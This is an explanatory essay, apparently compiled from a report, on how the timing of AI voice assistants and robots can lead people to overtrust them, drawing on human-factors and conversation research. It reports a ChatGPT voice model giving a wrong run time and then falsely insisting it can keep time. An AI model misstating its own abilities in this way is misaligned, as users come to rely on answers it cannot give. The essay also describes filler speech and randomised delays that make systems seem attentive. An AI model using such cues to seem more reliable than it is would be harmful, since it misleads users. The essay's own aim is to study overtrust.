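# Responsive timing and overtrust in human-AI teams

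## What overtrust and responsive timing mean

Overtrust is trust in a machine that exceeds what the machine can do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have long worried about it in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The same worry now extends to voice assistants, coding tools and robots. These systems bring another possible cause of overtrust, their timing, which has little to do with how often they are right. People respond to how soon a system replies, how it takes turns, whether it reacts to what they have just done, and whether it moves in step with them.

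### An attentive voice and a wrong answer

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex voice model for ChatGPT that listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) promises quick back-and-forth, silence while the user thinks, and backchannels, the short signals such as "mhmm" that a listener gives while the other person keeps speaking. The announcement says these signals are there "so you know it's following along". A day later the TikTok user Husk asked the model how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered "two" instead of four, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported.

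Husk had caught an earlier ChatGPT voice model in a worse error. He asked it to time his one-mile run and came back about five seconds later, and it gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds, according to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026). That model could not keep time. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a known issue" when an interviewer showed him the video. Husk then played Altman's remark to ChatGPT, which replied, "I definitely have a time capability."

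Husk did not overtrust the assistant, since he knew the right answers and was looking for mistakes. But a runner who really wanted a mile time would have had little to go on except the assistant's manner, including the timing of its replies. Neither outlet measured how fast those replies came. Does good timing lead people to credit a system with understanding or reliability that it lacks, and do they then act on that belief?

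OpenAI's GPT-Live handles the conversation and keeps talking while a separate model, GPT-5.5 at launch, does web searches and harder reasoning. The component that times the "mhmm" is therefore often not the one that works out the answer. OpenAI has since opened a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers for use in their own websites, apps and customer service systems, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026), so many callers will encounter this kind of timing without having chosen it.

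### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as following advice or leaving a task to the system. The two usually go together, but Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice.

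Calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the system's reliability. Lee and See show it on a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal. Overtrust is the area above the diagonal, where trust exceeds capability, and distrust is the area below it.

A high trust rating alone is therefore not evidence of overtrust. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested three assistants with 60 prompts each, all built on false news claims. ChatGPT Voice repeated the falsehood 13 times, and Amazon's Alexa+ never did. A third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist, so these counts don't measure everyday accuracy. But if people rated their trust in both assistants at six out of seven, the rating for Alexa+ would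 be better founded on this kind of task, and the ratings alone would not show that.

Trust ratings and system accuracy are also measured in different units, and nobody knows how many right answers out of a hundred a trust rating of six stands for. To show overtrust, a researcher has to either ask people how often they think the system is right and compare their answers with its actual accuracy, or change the system's reliability and see whether trust changes with it. Many researchers do neither. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain their outputs, observes that much of the field still measures trust with one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and something else.

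An overall rating also hides how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A user could be right to trust GPT-Live-1 to wait through a pause but wrong to trust it to count letters. If timing does produce overtrust, one likely way is that users who rightly trust how the system handles conversation come to trust its answers more than they should.

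Overreliance is the behavioural counterpart of overtrust. It means following a system when it is wrong, and is measured as the share of wrong advice that a person follows. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Measuring either one requires knowing whether the advice was right, not only how often people followed it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined about 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them the user asked for support or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on. The transcripts do not establish which answers were correct, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 71% was overreliance. They also do not record what those users privately thought.

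*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies of calibrated trust and studies of appropriate reliance measure largely the same thing, such as how often people follow an AI's predictions. A paper with "trust" in its title may therefore report an attitude, a behaviour, or a behaviour used to measure an attitude. The distinction between attitude and behaviour matters a great deal when studying timing, because a delay could easily change how people feel about an assistant without changing what they do.

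### Four properties of timing

Response latency is the time between the end of a person's input and the start of the system's response. If a programmer stops typing and a coding assistant's suggestion begins to appear 300 milliseconds later, the latency is 300 milliseconds, no matter how long the suggestion takes to finish.

Turn-taking is how partners alternate, including the gaps, overlaps and interruptions. ChatGPT's previous voice mode waited for silence before replying, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of a turn. The model would then interrupt someone who had only paused to find a word.

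Contingency is the degree to which a system's actions depend on what the person has just done. Suppose two robots watch someone sort parts on a bench. One turns its head towards whichever part the person picks up, and the other makes the same head movements, equally often, from a recording. Only the first robot is contingent, although an observer who saw just the robots could not tell them apart.

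Synchrony is moving or making sounds at the same time and pace as a partner, as when a robot arm taps a table in time with a person's tapping. It often arises in joint action, where two or more agents coordinate their actions in space and time to bring about a change, such as when two people carry a table through a door.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. A metronome keeps synchrony with a pianist but has no contingency, because only the pianist adjusts. A software agent that works for an hour and returns exactly the report its user asked for has high contingency but very long latency. An experiment that varies only the delay before an answer therefore tests one property out of four, and a null result is weak evidence about a robot that follows a person's gaze.

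Responsive timing fits what the other party is doing, and speed is only one part of that fit. The old voice mode was too fast when it broke in on a speaker's pause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the newer models can follow pauses, interruptions and changes in pace, so their timing depends on the speaker's and they sometimes hold back. A listening noise such as "mhmm" is unresponsive, however prompt, if it carries on regardless of what the speaker does or wants. Gizmodo reported one early user's complaint that GPT-Live-1 could not stop making such noises, although OpenAI says it will stay quiet when a user asks.

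### A worked measure of overreliance

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A person makes 100 decisions, each between two options, with advice from an AI that is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Only the speed of the advice changes, not its content.

| | Slow advice | Fast advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 14 | 18 |
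| Agreement with the AI, of 100 | 90 | 96 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 90% |
| Final decisions correct, of 100 | 82 | 80 |

With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one. Slow advice therefore gives 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, and fast advice gives 78 + 2 = 80. The AI alone would have made 80 correct decisions, so the person adds two when the advice is slow and none when it is fast.

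Comparing how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice, as *Engaging with AI* (2025) does, is more informative than looking at agreement alone. With slow advice the rates are 95% and 70%, a gap of 25 points. With fast advice they are 97.5% and 90%, a gap of only 7.5 points, so the person has become worse at telling good advice from bad. Someone who looked only at agreement would see it rise from 90 to 96 and might well report that fast advice was more persuasive.

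More overreliance does not always mean worse decisions, however. Write p for the share of cases in which the AI is right, a for the share of right advice that the person follows, and o for overreliance. Then:

final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

Fast advice raises a, the rate at which people accept correct advice, by 0.025 and o, the rate at which they accept wrong advice, by 0.20. When p, the AI's accuracy, is 0.80, the first change adds 2 points to final accuracy and the second subtracts 4. The two effects balance when p is about 0.89. If the AI were right in 95% of cases, the same changes would raise final accuracy from 91.75% to about 93.1%. Whether a habit of quick agreement does harm therefore depends on how reliable the AI is and on how serious its rare errors are, and an accuracy score doesn't measure the seriousness of errors.

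A known weakness of the simple measure of overreliance is that it includes wrong answers the person would have given without the AI. Raees and Papangelis describe the usual remedy, which is to have people answer alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and counts a switch to the AI's wrong answer as overreliance. Suppose that in the example the person's first answer matches the AI's wrong answer in 8 of the 20 cases, and the person keeps it. In the 12 cases where they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer 6 times with slow advice and 10 times with fast advice, so overreliance on the stricter measure is 50% with slow advice and 83% with fast.

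By both measures, people followed four more wrong answers when advice came faster. The shared mistakes inflate the level of overreliance in each condition but not the difference between conditions, which is what an experiment on timing is meant to measure. The stricter method, used in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, has people answer before they see any advice. If fast advice works by arriving before people have made up their minds, this method removes the effect being tested.

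### Four views and where they part

Researchers have offered four broad views of how a system's response timing affects people. The first is that people apply the habits of human conversation to machines and take a prompt, well-timed reply as a sign of understanding. The second is that fast advice reaches people before they have formed their own judgement, so they follow it without weighing it. This view draws on work on automation bias (using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information and judgement) and automation complacency (checking a system less than its error rate warrants). The third is that people trust slower answers more because they read the delay as effort or thought. The fourth is that a system's record of being right or wrong matters far more than its timing.

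The four views address more than one question, so more than one can be correct. The second and third would both be correct if slower answers earned higher trust ratings while faster ones led people to follow more wrong advice. The views do conflict on three points.

One question is whether a machine's response timing is informative. Between people, a quick and fitting reply is hard to produce without having followed what the other person said, but a voice model that passes hard questions to another model can do it. Timing can still be informative in some products. ChatGPT Voice lets users choose how long the model reasons before it answers, so a slower answer there may have had more work put into it. Where timing tracks quality, people who adjust their trust to it are well calibrated, and there is no overtrust to explain.

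Another question is whether the effects are real. A difference between fast and slow systems could come from irritation at waiting, or from a change of voice that accompanied the change of speed, or it might not replicate. The view that reliability matters most also predicts that any effect of timing will be small compared with the effect of the system's errors, once people have seen enough of them.

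The last question is whether the effects extend to people's decisions. When OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with its predecessor, it asked about overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. The new models clearly did better, but these measures don't show whether people accept the models' mistakes. A study of chatbot warmth makes it at least plausible that a system's manner can have that effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Some participants had a warm chatbot and others a neutral one that gave the same answers, and all were free to check elsewhere. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with it more often when it was wrong. Warmth comes from wording, though, and timing may not have the same effect.

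## The view that prompt replies are taken as understanding

On the first view, people take a quick, fitting reply from another person as a sign of understanding, and they carry this habit over to machines. There is strong evidence that people do this with each other, and much of it comes from gaps of a fraction of a second before replies.

### Why a quick reply takes understanding

The most common gap between one person's turn and the next is about 200 milliseconds. Levinson (2023) points out in *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* that this is close to the fastest a person can respond to any expected signal. But finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds, and composing a sentence takes well over a second. Anyone who waited for silence before planning a reply would respond at least 400 milliseconds later than people usually do.

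Speakers can reply promptly because they begin planning their reply partway through the other person's turn, while still listening, and predict both how the turn will end and when. Suppose a colleague asks, "Are you free on Thursday to look at the budget?" The listener can start checking her memory at "Thursday" and may have an answer ready by "look at". If the question ends in a way she did not foresee, her answer will come late or will not fit. Because anyone can say "yes" quickly, a prompt reply is evidence of understanding only if it also fits the question.

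People everywhere have had the chance to learn to associate prompt replies with understanding. Levinson cites a comparison of ten languages in which average reply timing stayed within 200 milliseconds of the overall norm, and sign languages have the same typical gap. There is also some direct evidence that people who reply quickly are listening. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* (West, Huston and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of about 300 students, each talking with a stranger for ten minutes. The more often students asked follow-up questions, or acknowledged and paraphrased what they had heard, the faster the replies came. The link was less consistent in a second study, of brief small talk. West and colleagues also note that nods and sounds like "uh-huh" are weaker evidence of listening, because people can produce them while pretending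 to listen.

Quick replies have drawbacks, though. Hustá and Meyer note that planning what to say and listening compete for attention. They used EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) to track people's attention to speech while they prepared to name a picture. *Timing in Conversation* (2023) treats why people reply so fast as an open question, since haste makes their speech less fluent and talking at the same time may harm mutual understanding. Some quick replies also need very little understanding. "Fine, thanks" fits "How are you?" whether or not the person replying was paying attention. A prompt reply is good evidence of understanding when the question was hard to predict and the answer addresses its particulars.

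### What Templeton and colleagues measured

The best-known evidence that people respond to these gaps comes from Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*. They put 66 undergraduates into same-gender groups of eleven, and each student talked for ten minutes with every other member of the group. This produced 322 conversations, mostly between strangers. Afterwards the students privately rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation, then watched a video of it and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

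For a second study, 22 of the students returned and each talked with three close friends. The friends gave all their conversations similarly high ratings, so the researchers could not compare one conversation with another, but they could compare faster and slower stretches of the same conversation. The table gives the main results as standardised coefficients. The coefficient of −0.28, for example, means that when the average gap was one standard deviation longer, felt connection was about 0.28 standard deviations lower.

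| Effect of longer gaps | On connection | On enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, comparing conversations | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Strangers, comparing 30-second stretches | −0.03 | – |
| Friends, comparing 30-second stretches | −0.07 | – |
| Comparing people, by how their partners felt | −0.63 | −0.64 |

The two largest figures are averages over each person's conversations. Averaging removes a lot of noise, so these figures do not show that timing explains most of how any one conversation feels. The moment-to-moment effects are very small. When the researchers separated the two speakers' gaps, the partner's speed mattered more than a person's own (−0.22 against −0.08 for connection between strangers). The partner's speed is the relevant measure for machines, because a user hears how fast the assistant replies and has little control over it.

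None of this shows that quick replies cause connection. People who are enjoying themselves may reply faster, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that enjoyment and quick replies reinforce each other. The enjoyment score also included a question about how well the conversation "flowed", which is nearly a question about timing.

To test for causation, they edited clips of about 23 seconds from six of the conversations, changing only the silences between turns. The original gaps averaged 279 milliseconds. The fast version cut them to a fifth of their length, about 56 milliseconds, and the slow version doubled them to about 557. Each of 450 online listeners heard all six clips, each in a randomly chosen version, and judged how much the speakers had enjoyed the conversation and how connected they had felt.

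Listeners rated the speakers as more connected, and as enjoying themselves more, when the gaps were shorter than in the original. Doubling the gaps lowered the enjoyment ratings but did not significantly lower the connection ratings. A second sample showed the same pattern. The words, voices and topic stayed the same, so the silences must have made the difference, and nobody had told the listeners to pay attention to them. The effect was modest. The reported statistics (F = 49.4 for enjoyment and 28.5 for connection) convert to roughly 4% and 2% of the variation in ratings, after setting aside differences between listeners and between clips.

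### An honest signal, for people

Templeton and colleagues call fast replies an "honest signal" of connection, a term from biology for a signal that is hard to give without having the quality it indicates. They argue that a reply within about 250 milliseconds is too quick for conscious control, so a speaker cannot fake it. To reply that fast, a listener has to predict how the other person's sentence will end, which he can't do at will if he hasn't been following it, even though he could still fake a smile.

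Prompt replies don't always show understanding, even between people. A speaker can reply quickly by preparing a remark and ignoring what the other person says, as people do in arguments. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that fast replies in a quarrel might mean the two sides are not listening. Their participants were students making polite conversation, with nothing to negotiate and no facts to get right.

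A more serious problem is that reply timing can be faked. The researchers did this in the clips with audio software, and the listeners responded to the faked timing. A person's reply speed is a reliable signal because people can only plan speech so fast, but recordings and machines don't have that limit. A company can make its voice assistant reply faster without improving how well it understands the user.

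It is also unclear whether listeners take a fast reply as a sign of understanding in particular. Chicago Booth's *Conversation bubbles as puzzle pieces*, an article on the psychology of conversation, treats reply speed as a sign of the partner's interest and attention. A partner can be attentive and still misunderstand. Ratings of connection would be much the same whether listeners took speed as a sign of attention or of understanding, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart.

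### What a delay tells a listener

*The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (Brennan and Williams, 1995) is an older study that deals more directly with knowledge. It tested whether listeners can judge a speaker's "feeling of knowing", the psychological term for a person's sense that an answer is somewhere in memory. Participants answered general knowledge questions aloud, reported how sure they were of knowing each answer, and then tried to recognise the right answer in a test. Other people listened to the spoken responses and rated how likely the speaker was to know the answer.

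When speakers gave an answer, listeners thought them less likely to know it after a longer delay or if their tone rose. When speakers gave a non-answer such as "I don't know", a longer delay made listeners think them more likely to know. Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings so that the same response came after either one second or five. Listeners rated speakers as more likely to know when an answer came after one second rather than five, or a non-answer after five rather than one. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" lowered the ratings for answers further and raised those for non-answers.

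The reversal is the most informative result, because a quick "I don't know" should also have made a good impression if listeners simply liked fast speakers. They seem instead to have inferred that a person who gives up at once probably has nothing to retrieve, while one who struggles first may nearly have the answer. This supports the first view much better than ratings of connection do, because the listeners were judging knowledge. But the delays compared were one second and five, both long for conversation, so the result may not hold for 200 milliseconds against 700. The listeners were also judging people, not AI systems, and a person's delay can indicate how sure they are without indicating whether they are right.

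After a request or an invitation, a delay suggests reluctance. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, played 32 Dutch speakers recorded requests and invitations followed by "yes" or "no" after either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. The N400, a brain response that grows when a word fits poorly with what the listener expects, was larger after a quick "no" than after a quick "yes". After a full second the difference disappeared, presumably because listeners had begun to expect a refusal. In real conversations, refusals do outnumber acceptances once the gap reaches about 700 milliseconds. Bögels and colleagues also cite research in which speakers paused longer before lying. A pause can therefore suggest doubt, reluctance or deceit, depending on what the speaker has been asked.

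How people take a silence also depends on their relationship. In *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked at silences of more than two seconds in conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Friends had more of these silences and felt more connected as they entered one, whereas strangers felt less connected. Three research assistants who did not know which pairs were friends rated 100 of the silences from video. They found those between strangers more awkward, increasingly so the longer they lasted. Friends were more likely to laugh during a silence, and strangers were more likely to change the subject after it.

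So people interpret a gap based on the question and what they know about the other person, rather than by a fixed rule that fast is good and slow is bad. This counts somewhat against the first view, which requires people to keep interpreting timing the same way when their partner is not human. Someone who can learn that a friend's silence is comfortable might also learn that an assistant's quick reply means little. But friends learn this over years together, and a new user of a voice assistant is more like a stranger.

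### Prediction and commitment in joint action

Partners in a physical task also have to predict each other. If two people pass buckets along a line, each must reach out at the right moment, before the other has finished moving. The more tightly they coordinate, the more exact their expectations must be about what the other will do, where and when. A person who acts on such an expectation shows that they are relying on it. *Observing Joint Action* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) proposes that this puts pressure on the partner not to let them down, so well-coordinated partners will look more committed to the task.

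In the first experiment, 219 adults in the United States read about Peter, who has to clear a pile of sand, and his neighbour Thomas, who finds the sand blocking his way and decides to help for a bit. Each participant watched two videos of about 40 seconds. In one, the men formed a chain, with one filling a bucket and passing it to the other to empty, and in the other they worked side by side with a bucket each. Both videos showed the same number of steps taken and buckets cleared. Participants then estimated how long Thomas would keep helping.

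Participants expected the helper to stay for an average of 31.8 minutes when the men worked as a chain and 29.0 minutes when they worked in parallel, a small difference (d = 0.18, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). The gap was wider in their answers to the first video they saw, before they had another to compare it with (32.5 minutes against 26.2). Few participants thought the helper was obliged to stay (13% for the chain and 12% for parallel work), so they do not seem to have been applying an explicit rule about promises.

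Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the helper's phone rang just as the video ended, and participants thought him less likely to take the call if he had been working in the chain. In the other, participants who imagined themselves in the helper's place expected to stay longer, which fits social pressure. The men's movements were not synchronised in either video, so moving in step cannot explain the difference.

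Coordination reveals different things about a partner depending on how it comes about. Michael, McEllin and Felber (2020), in *Prosocial effects of coordination*, define it as adapting one's actions or decisions to those of someone else, and note that only one side may be adapting. If two people keep time only because both follow the same external beat, neither learns anything about the other's willingness to adapt. Similarly, if a robot would hand over parts exactly when anyone reached for them, until somebody switched it off, its good timing shows only that it can track a hand, even though it may seem committed to the job.

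### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to change a belief when new evidence comes in, makes it possible to see where the habit goes wrong. Take 100 exchanges between people, and suppose that the listener understands in 50 of them. Suppose also that a prompt reply follows in 60% of the cases with understanding and 20% of those without. All these figures are invented. There will be 30 prompt replies with understanding and 10 without, so a speaker who gets a prompt reply should raise the probability of being understood from 50% to 30 in 40, or 75%:

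P(understood | prompt) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 0.6 to 0.2, or three to one. If a machine replies promptly in 60% of cases whether or not it has understood, it gives 30 prompt replies with understanding and 30 without, and the probability stays at 50%. If it were faster, and prompt 99% of the time either way, the ratio would still be one to one and the user would still learn nothing from its timing.

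A user who applies the human ratio to this machine puts the probability that it understood at 75%, when the right figure is 50%. The error grows if the user treats each prompt reply as independent evidence, since a second reply raises the probability to 90% and a third to about 96%. This would be overconfident even with a person, because someone who replies quickly once tends to do so again for the same reasons.

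The first view predicts distrust of slow machines as well as overtrust of fast ones, because the habit also applies to slow replies. On the same figures, people reply slowly in 40% of cases when they understand and 80% when they don't, so a slow reply from a person should lower the probability of understanding from 50% to 33%. A user who makes this adjustment for a slow but capable system will trust it too little.

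Some real designs come close to the one-to-one ratio. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) describes a voice agent with two models. A fast "Talker" produces filler speech until a slower "Reasoner" has supplied something to say. The user hears only the Talker, and its opening words arrive before the Reasoner has contributed anything, so they come at the same speed whether the eventual answer is good or bad. OpenAI's GPT-Live divides the work similarly. In other systems the ratio may be somewhat above one, for instance if the model replies more slowly when it has not recognized the user's words. Only tests of those systems can measure it.

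The content of a reply is still good evidence of understanding. If an assistant answers the question about Thursday's budget meeting by pointing out that the user has a dentist's appointment that afternoon, it has evidently understood the day and the request. The user can tell this from the words, and could tell it just as well if the reply came ten seconds later.

### From feeling connected to believing the answer

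Even if people do read promptness as understanding, they must also conclude that the system is likely to be right before they overtrust it. In their 2022 experiments, Templeton and colleagues asked only about enjoyment and connection, not whether the quicker speakers seemed better informed, and nobody had to act on what a speaker said.

Michael and colleagues came close to testing this step in the sand experiments, where they also asked how effective the two men had been. In the first experiment, the average ratings were 3.21 out of 6 for the chain and 3.13 for parallel work, a difference well within chance. The later experiments found no significant difference either. The closest to an exception was a separate check with 207 people, where the chain scored 3.85 and parallel work 3.42, a difference just short of statistical significance. Coordination made the helper look more willing to stay,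 but it didn't clearly make the pair look better at the job. However, viewers could see that the sand was being cleared at the same rate in both videos. Someone who asks a voice assistant about a drug dose usually can't see whether the answer is right, so the assistant's manner has more room to influence their judgement.

Much of the other evidence that coordination raises trust concerns trust in a partner's goodwill. Michael, McEllin and Felber's review describes one common measure, a game in which a player decides how much money to pass to a partner. The sum is multiplied, often by three, and the partner may return any amount. A player who sends more is betting that the partner will be fair. That bet has little to do with the partner's competence at a task such as counting the letters in a word, and competence is more often the worry with an AI model.

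Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, found that people rely on a common pattern of prosody (the melody, loudness and pace of speech) to judge both how certain and how honest a speaker is. A voice that sounds sure may therefore also seem honest. This makes it more plausible that one feature of a speaker's manner could affect several judgements at once, although the finding concerns how people speak, not how long they wait before speaking.

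Brennan and Williams's findings suggest that overtrust could arise without connection, because listeners judged what a speaker knew directly from the delay. If people treat machines the same way, an assistant that answers a factual question after one second should seem better informed than one that gives the same answer after five. A quick "I couldn't find that" should also make users more inclined to give up than a slow one. Testing this second prediction would be a good way to tell this kind of inference from a simple liking for speed.

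A prompt reply should also raise a user's confidence that the answer is right by less than it raises their confidence that the assistant understood the question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant is right 80% of the time when it has understood the question and 10% of the time when it has not. A user who thinks there is a 50% chance that it understood should expect a right answer 45% of the time. If a prompt reply raises the first figure by 25 points, to 75%, the second should rise by only 17.5 points, to 62.5%. The smaller the gap between the assistant's two accuracy rates, the smaller that second rise should be. A user who assumes that an assistant must be right if it understood the question would be too confident, even if the quick reply really were a sign of understanding.

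## How reacting to a person makes a machine seem to have a mind

A toy in a shop window that laughs at random will sometimes laugh just after a customer speaks, and it will seem to have answered her at once. If she speaks again and the toy stays quiet, then laughs while she is silent, she learns that it wasn't responding to her. A toy with a microphone would laugh when she spoke and stay quiet otherwise. Its laughter would be contingent, meaning that it depended on her speech, even if it came no faster than the random toy's.

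### Why a reaction suggests an agent

A response that depends on what a person does is good evidence that a machine has detected the person's action, but a fast response alone is not. Detecting an action is much simpler than understanding it. An automatic door detects everyone who walks up to it, but few people think it has a mind. If reactions lead people to overtrust some machines, those people must be treating evidence that the machine has detected them as evidence that it understands what they mean, which they don't do with doors.

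Speed still matters, because a late reaction is hard to tell from a coincidence. Suppose the random toy laughs ten times a minute on average. The chance of hearing at least one laugh within t seconds of speaking is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/6)

or about 15% for one second and 81% for ten. A customer who hears a laugh within a second of nearly everything she says can soon rule out chance. If the toy with the microphone took anything up to ten seconds to react, she would need many more tries.

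### Infants and a faceless object

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested whether an unfamiliar object seems able to look at things when it reacts to an infant. They sat 83 twelve-month-olds in front of either an adult stranger or a furry brown object the size of a dog, with a beeper and a light inside. For some infants, the object beeped when they made a sound and flashed when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but on a schedule matched to another infant's session. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants but not for others.

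After a minute the object turned 45 degrees to one side. The researchers counted the infant's looks in that direction and subtracted looks the other way, so chance would give a score of zero.

| | Object reacted to the infant | Object did not react |
|---|---|---|
| With a face | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| Without a face | 1.35 | −0.46 |

Infants followed the turn of the faceless object only if it had reacted to them, and then about as much as they followed the adult stranger (a score of 1.62). The faceless object that did not react had the same fur, noises and movements, so those features cannot explain the difference. Infants also followed an object that had a face but did not react, and they did not follow more when it had a face and also reacted. Beier and Carey (2013) describe either a face or reactions to the infant as sufficient evidence, for an infant, that a new object has a direction of attention.

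The comparison also involved speed, since the researchers counted a reaction as contingent only if it came within a second. By that standard, the reactive objects responded to 90% of what infants did, and the others appeared to respond to 14% by coincidence. Infants also watched an assistant greet the object before the session, and only the reactive version answered her, so some of the effect may have come from seeing the object respond to someone else.

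Following a turn doesn't prove that an infant thinks the object has a mind, and Johnson and colleagues say their results do not settle the matter. Adults gave more explicit evidence in a separate study, in which Johnson had them watch an experimenter interact with the same object and then explain what they had seen. Some adults who saw a version with a face, or a version that reacted, gave explanations such as "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it." Nobody did so for the version with neither, which most adults described as a brown thing that made noise and turned. Both studies measured whether the object seemed to be an agent, not whether anyone would trust it with a task.

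### Telling a person from a program

Adults can detect another person from little more than how that person responds to them. In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009), pairs of people explored a virtual space by touch. Each person moved a cursor with a mouse and felt a vibration on the free hand when the cursor met something, according to *Perceptual Crossing*, a page from OIST, a research institute in Okinawa. The cursor could meet the partner's cursor, a moving object or a fixed object, and the vibration was either on or off.

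People could distinguish the partner's cursor and the moving object from the fixed object. They also found ways to bring about contact that both partners could feel. When two cursors meet, both people feel it and may turn back to find the cause, so they are likely to meet again, whereas an object does not turn back. Auvray and colleagues conclude that people recognise a partner partly through this shared activity and partly by how the partner moves. The experiment measured whether people noticed another person who was actually present.

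In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues, 2011), a computer program always controlled the face that volunteers saw on a screen, so any impression of a person was wrong. Each of the 128 volunteers looked at one of two squares on the screen, and an eye-tracker recorded the choice. The face then looked at either the same square or the other one. After six rounds, the volunteer judged whether another person or a program had been moving the eyes.

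The face took between 350 and 600 milliseconds to react, whichever way it looked. Pfeiffer and colleagues varied only how many times out of six it followed the volunteer's gaze, so differences in speed cannot account for the results. The effect depended on what volunteers believed about their supposed partner, an actor whom they had met at the start:

- If they thought that the partner knew nothing about their task, they answered "human" more often the more the eyes followed theirs.
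- If they thought that the partner was trying to help them, they answered "human" more often when the eyes nearly always followed or nearly always looked away. Always looking away is just as contingent as always following, since in both cases the volunteer's own gaze determines where the face looks.
- If they thought that the partner was trying to trick them, the number of times the eyes followed made no significant difference.

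Adding up numbers during the task did not significantly change the pattern with either a neutral or a helpful partner, which suggests that volunteers did not reach their answers by deliberate reasoning. But quite a few said afterwards that they had counted how often the eyes did what they expected. With the neutral partner, the effect appeared only among the faster half of responders, so people who thought for longer may have given the gaze less weight.

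This experiment measured whether the face seemed to have a person behind it. Users of an AI assistant usually know there is no person, so the results don't establish that they would credit the assistant with understanding.

Variation in timing can also make a machine seem human. In 2022, Francesca Ciardo, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology tested this in an experiment described in the institute's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*. Two people each sat beside an iCub, a humanoid robot, and each person and robot pressed buttons in response to images on a screen. Either a program or the person in the other pair controlled the robot. The program's reaction times fell within the human range but were not distributed like a person's.

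After 100 trials, participants guessed whether a person or a program had controlled the robot. Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that they were right about half the time when it was the program, no better than chance, and more than half the time when it was a person. IIT concludes that people could not tell that the programmed robot was programmed. But people who noticed nothing would answer "human" equally often in both cases. These participants seem to have done so more often when a person was in control, so something in real human timing still gave them a clue.

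The robot's reaction times varied, but not in response to its partner, so this cue is separate from contingency. One likely reason it works is that people associate varied behaviour with inner states. Participants in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* made this association and tended to think that machines had neither. A programmer can exploit the association by adding some randomness to a robot's delays, without making the robot any more capable.

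*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that judges in conversation took GPT-4.5, playing a persona, for the human more often than they did real people. A model can only do better than real people if the test measures how well it matches the judge's idea of a person. Wykowska told Wells that humanlike behaviour may help when people and robots work together, but that a robot used purely as a tool in an operating room is safer if it is predictable.

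### Nods at the right moment

A machine can seem human without seeming to understand. Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California came closer to testing whether a machine seems to understand with the Rapport Agent, an on-screen character that listens while someone tells a story. It nods when the speaker gets louder, asks a question or reaches a point where listeners usually give brief feedback. It also copies the speaker's nods, head shakes and shifts of posture. The software responds to head movements and the pitch and loudness of the voice but doesn't process the meaning of the words, so it would nod in the same places if the speaker talked nonsense with the same intonation.

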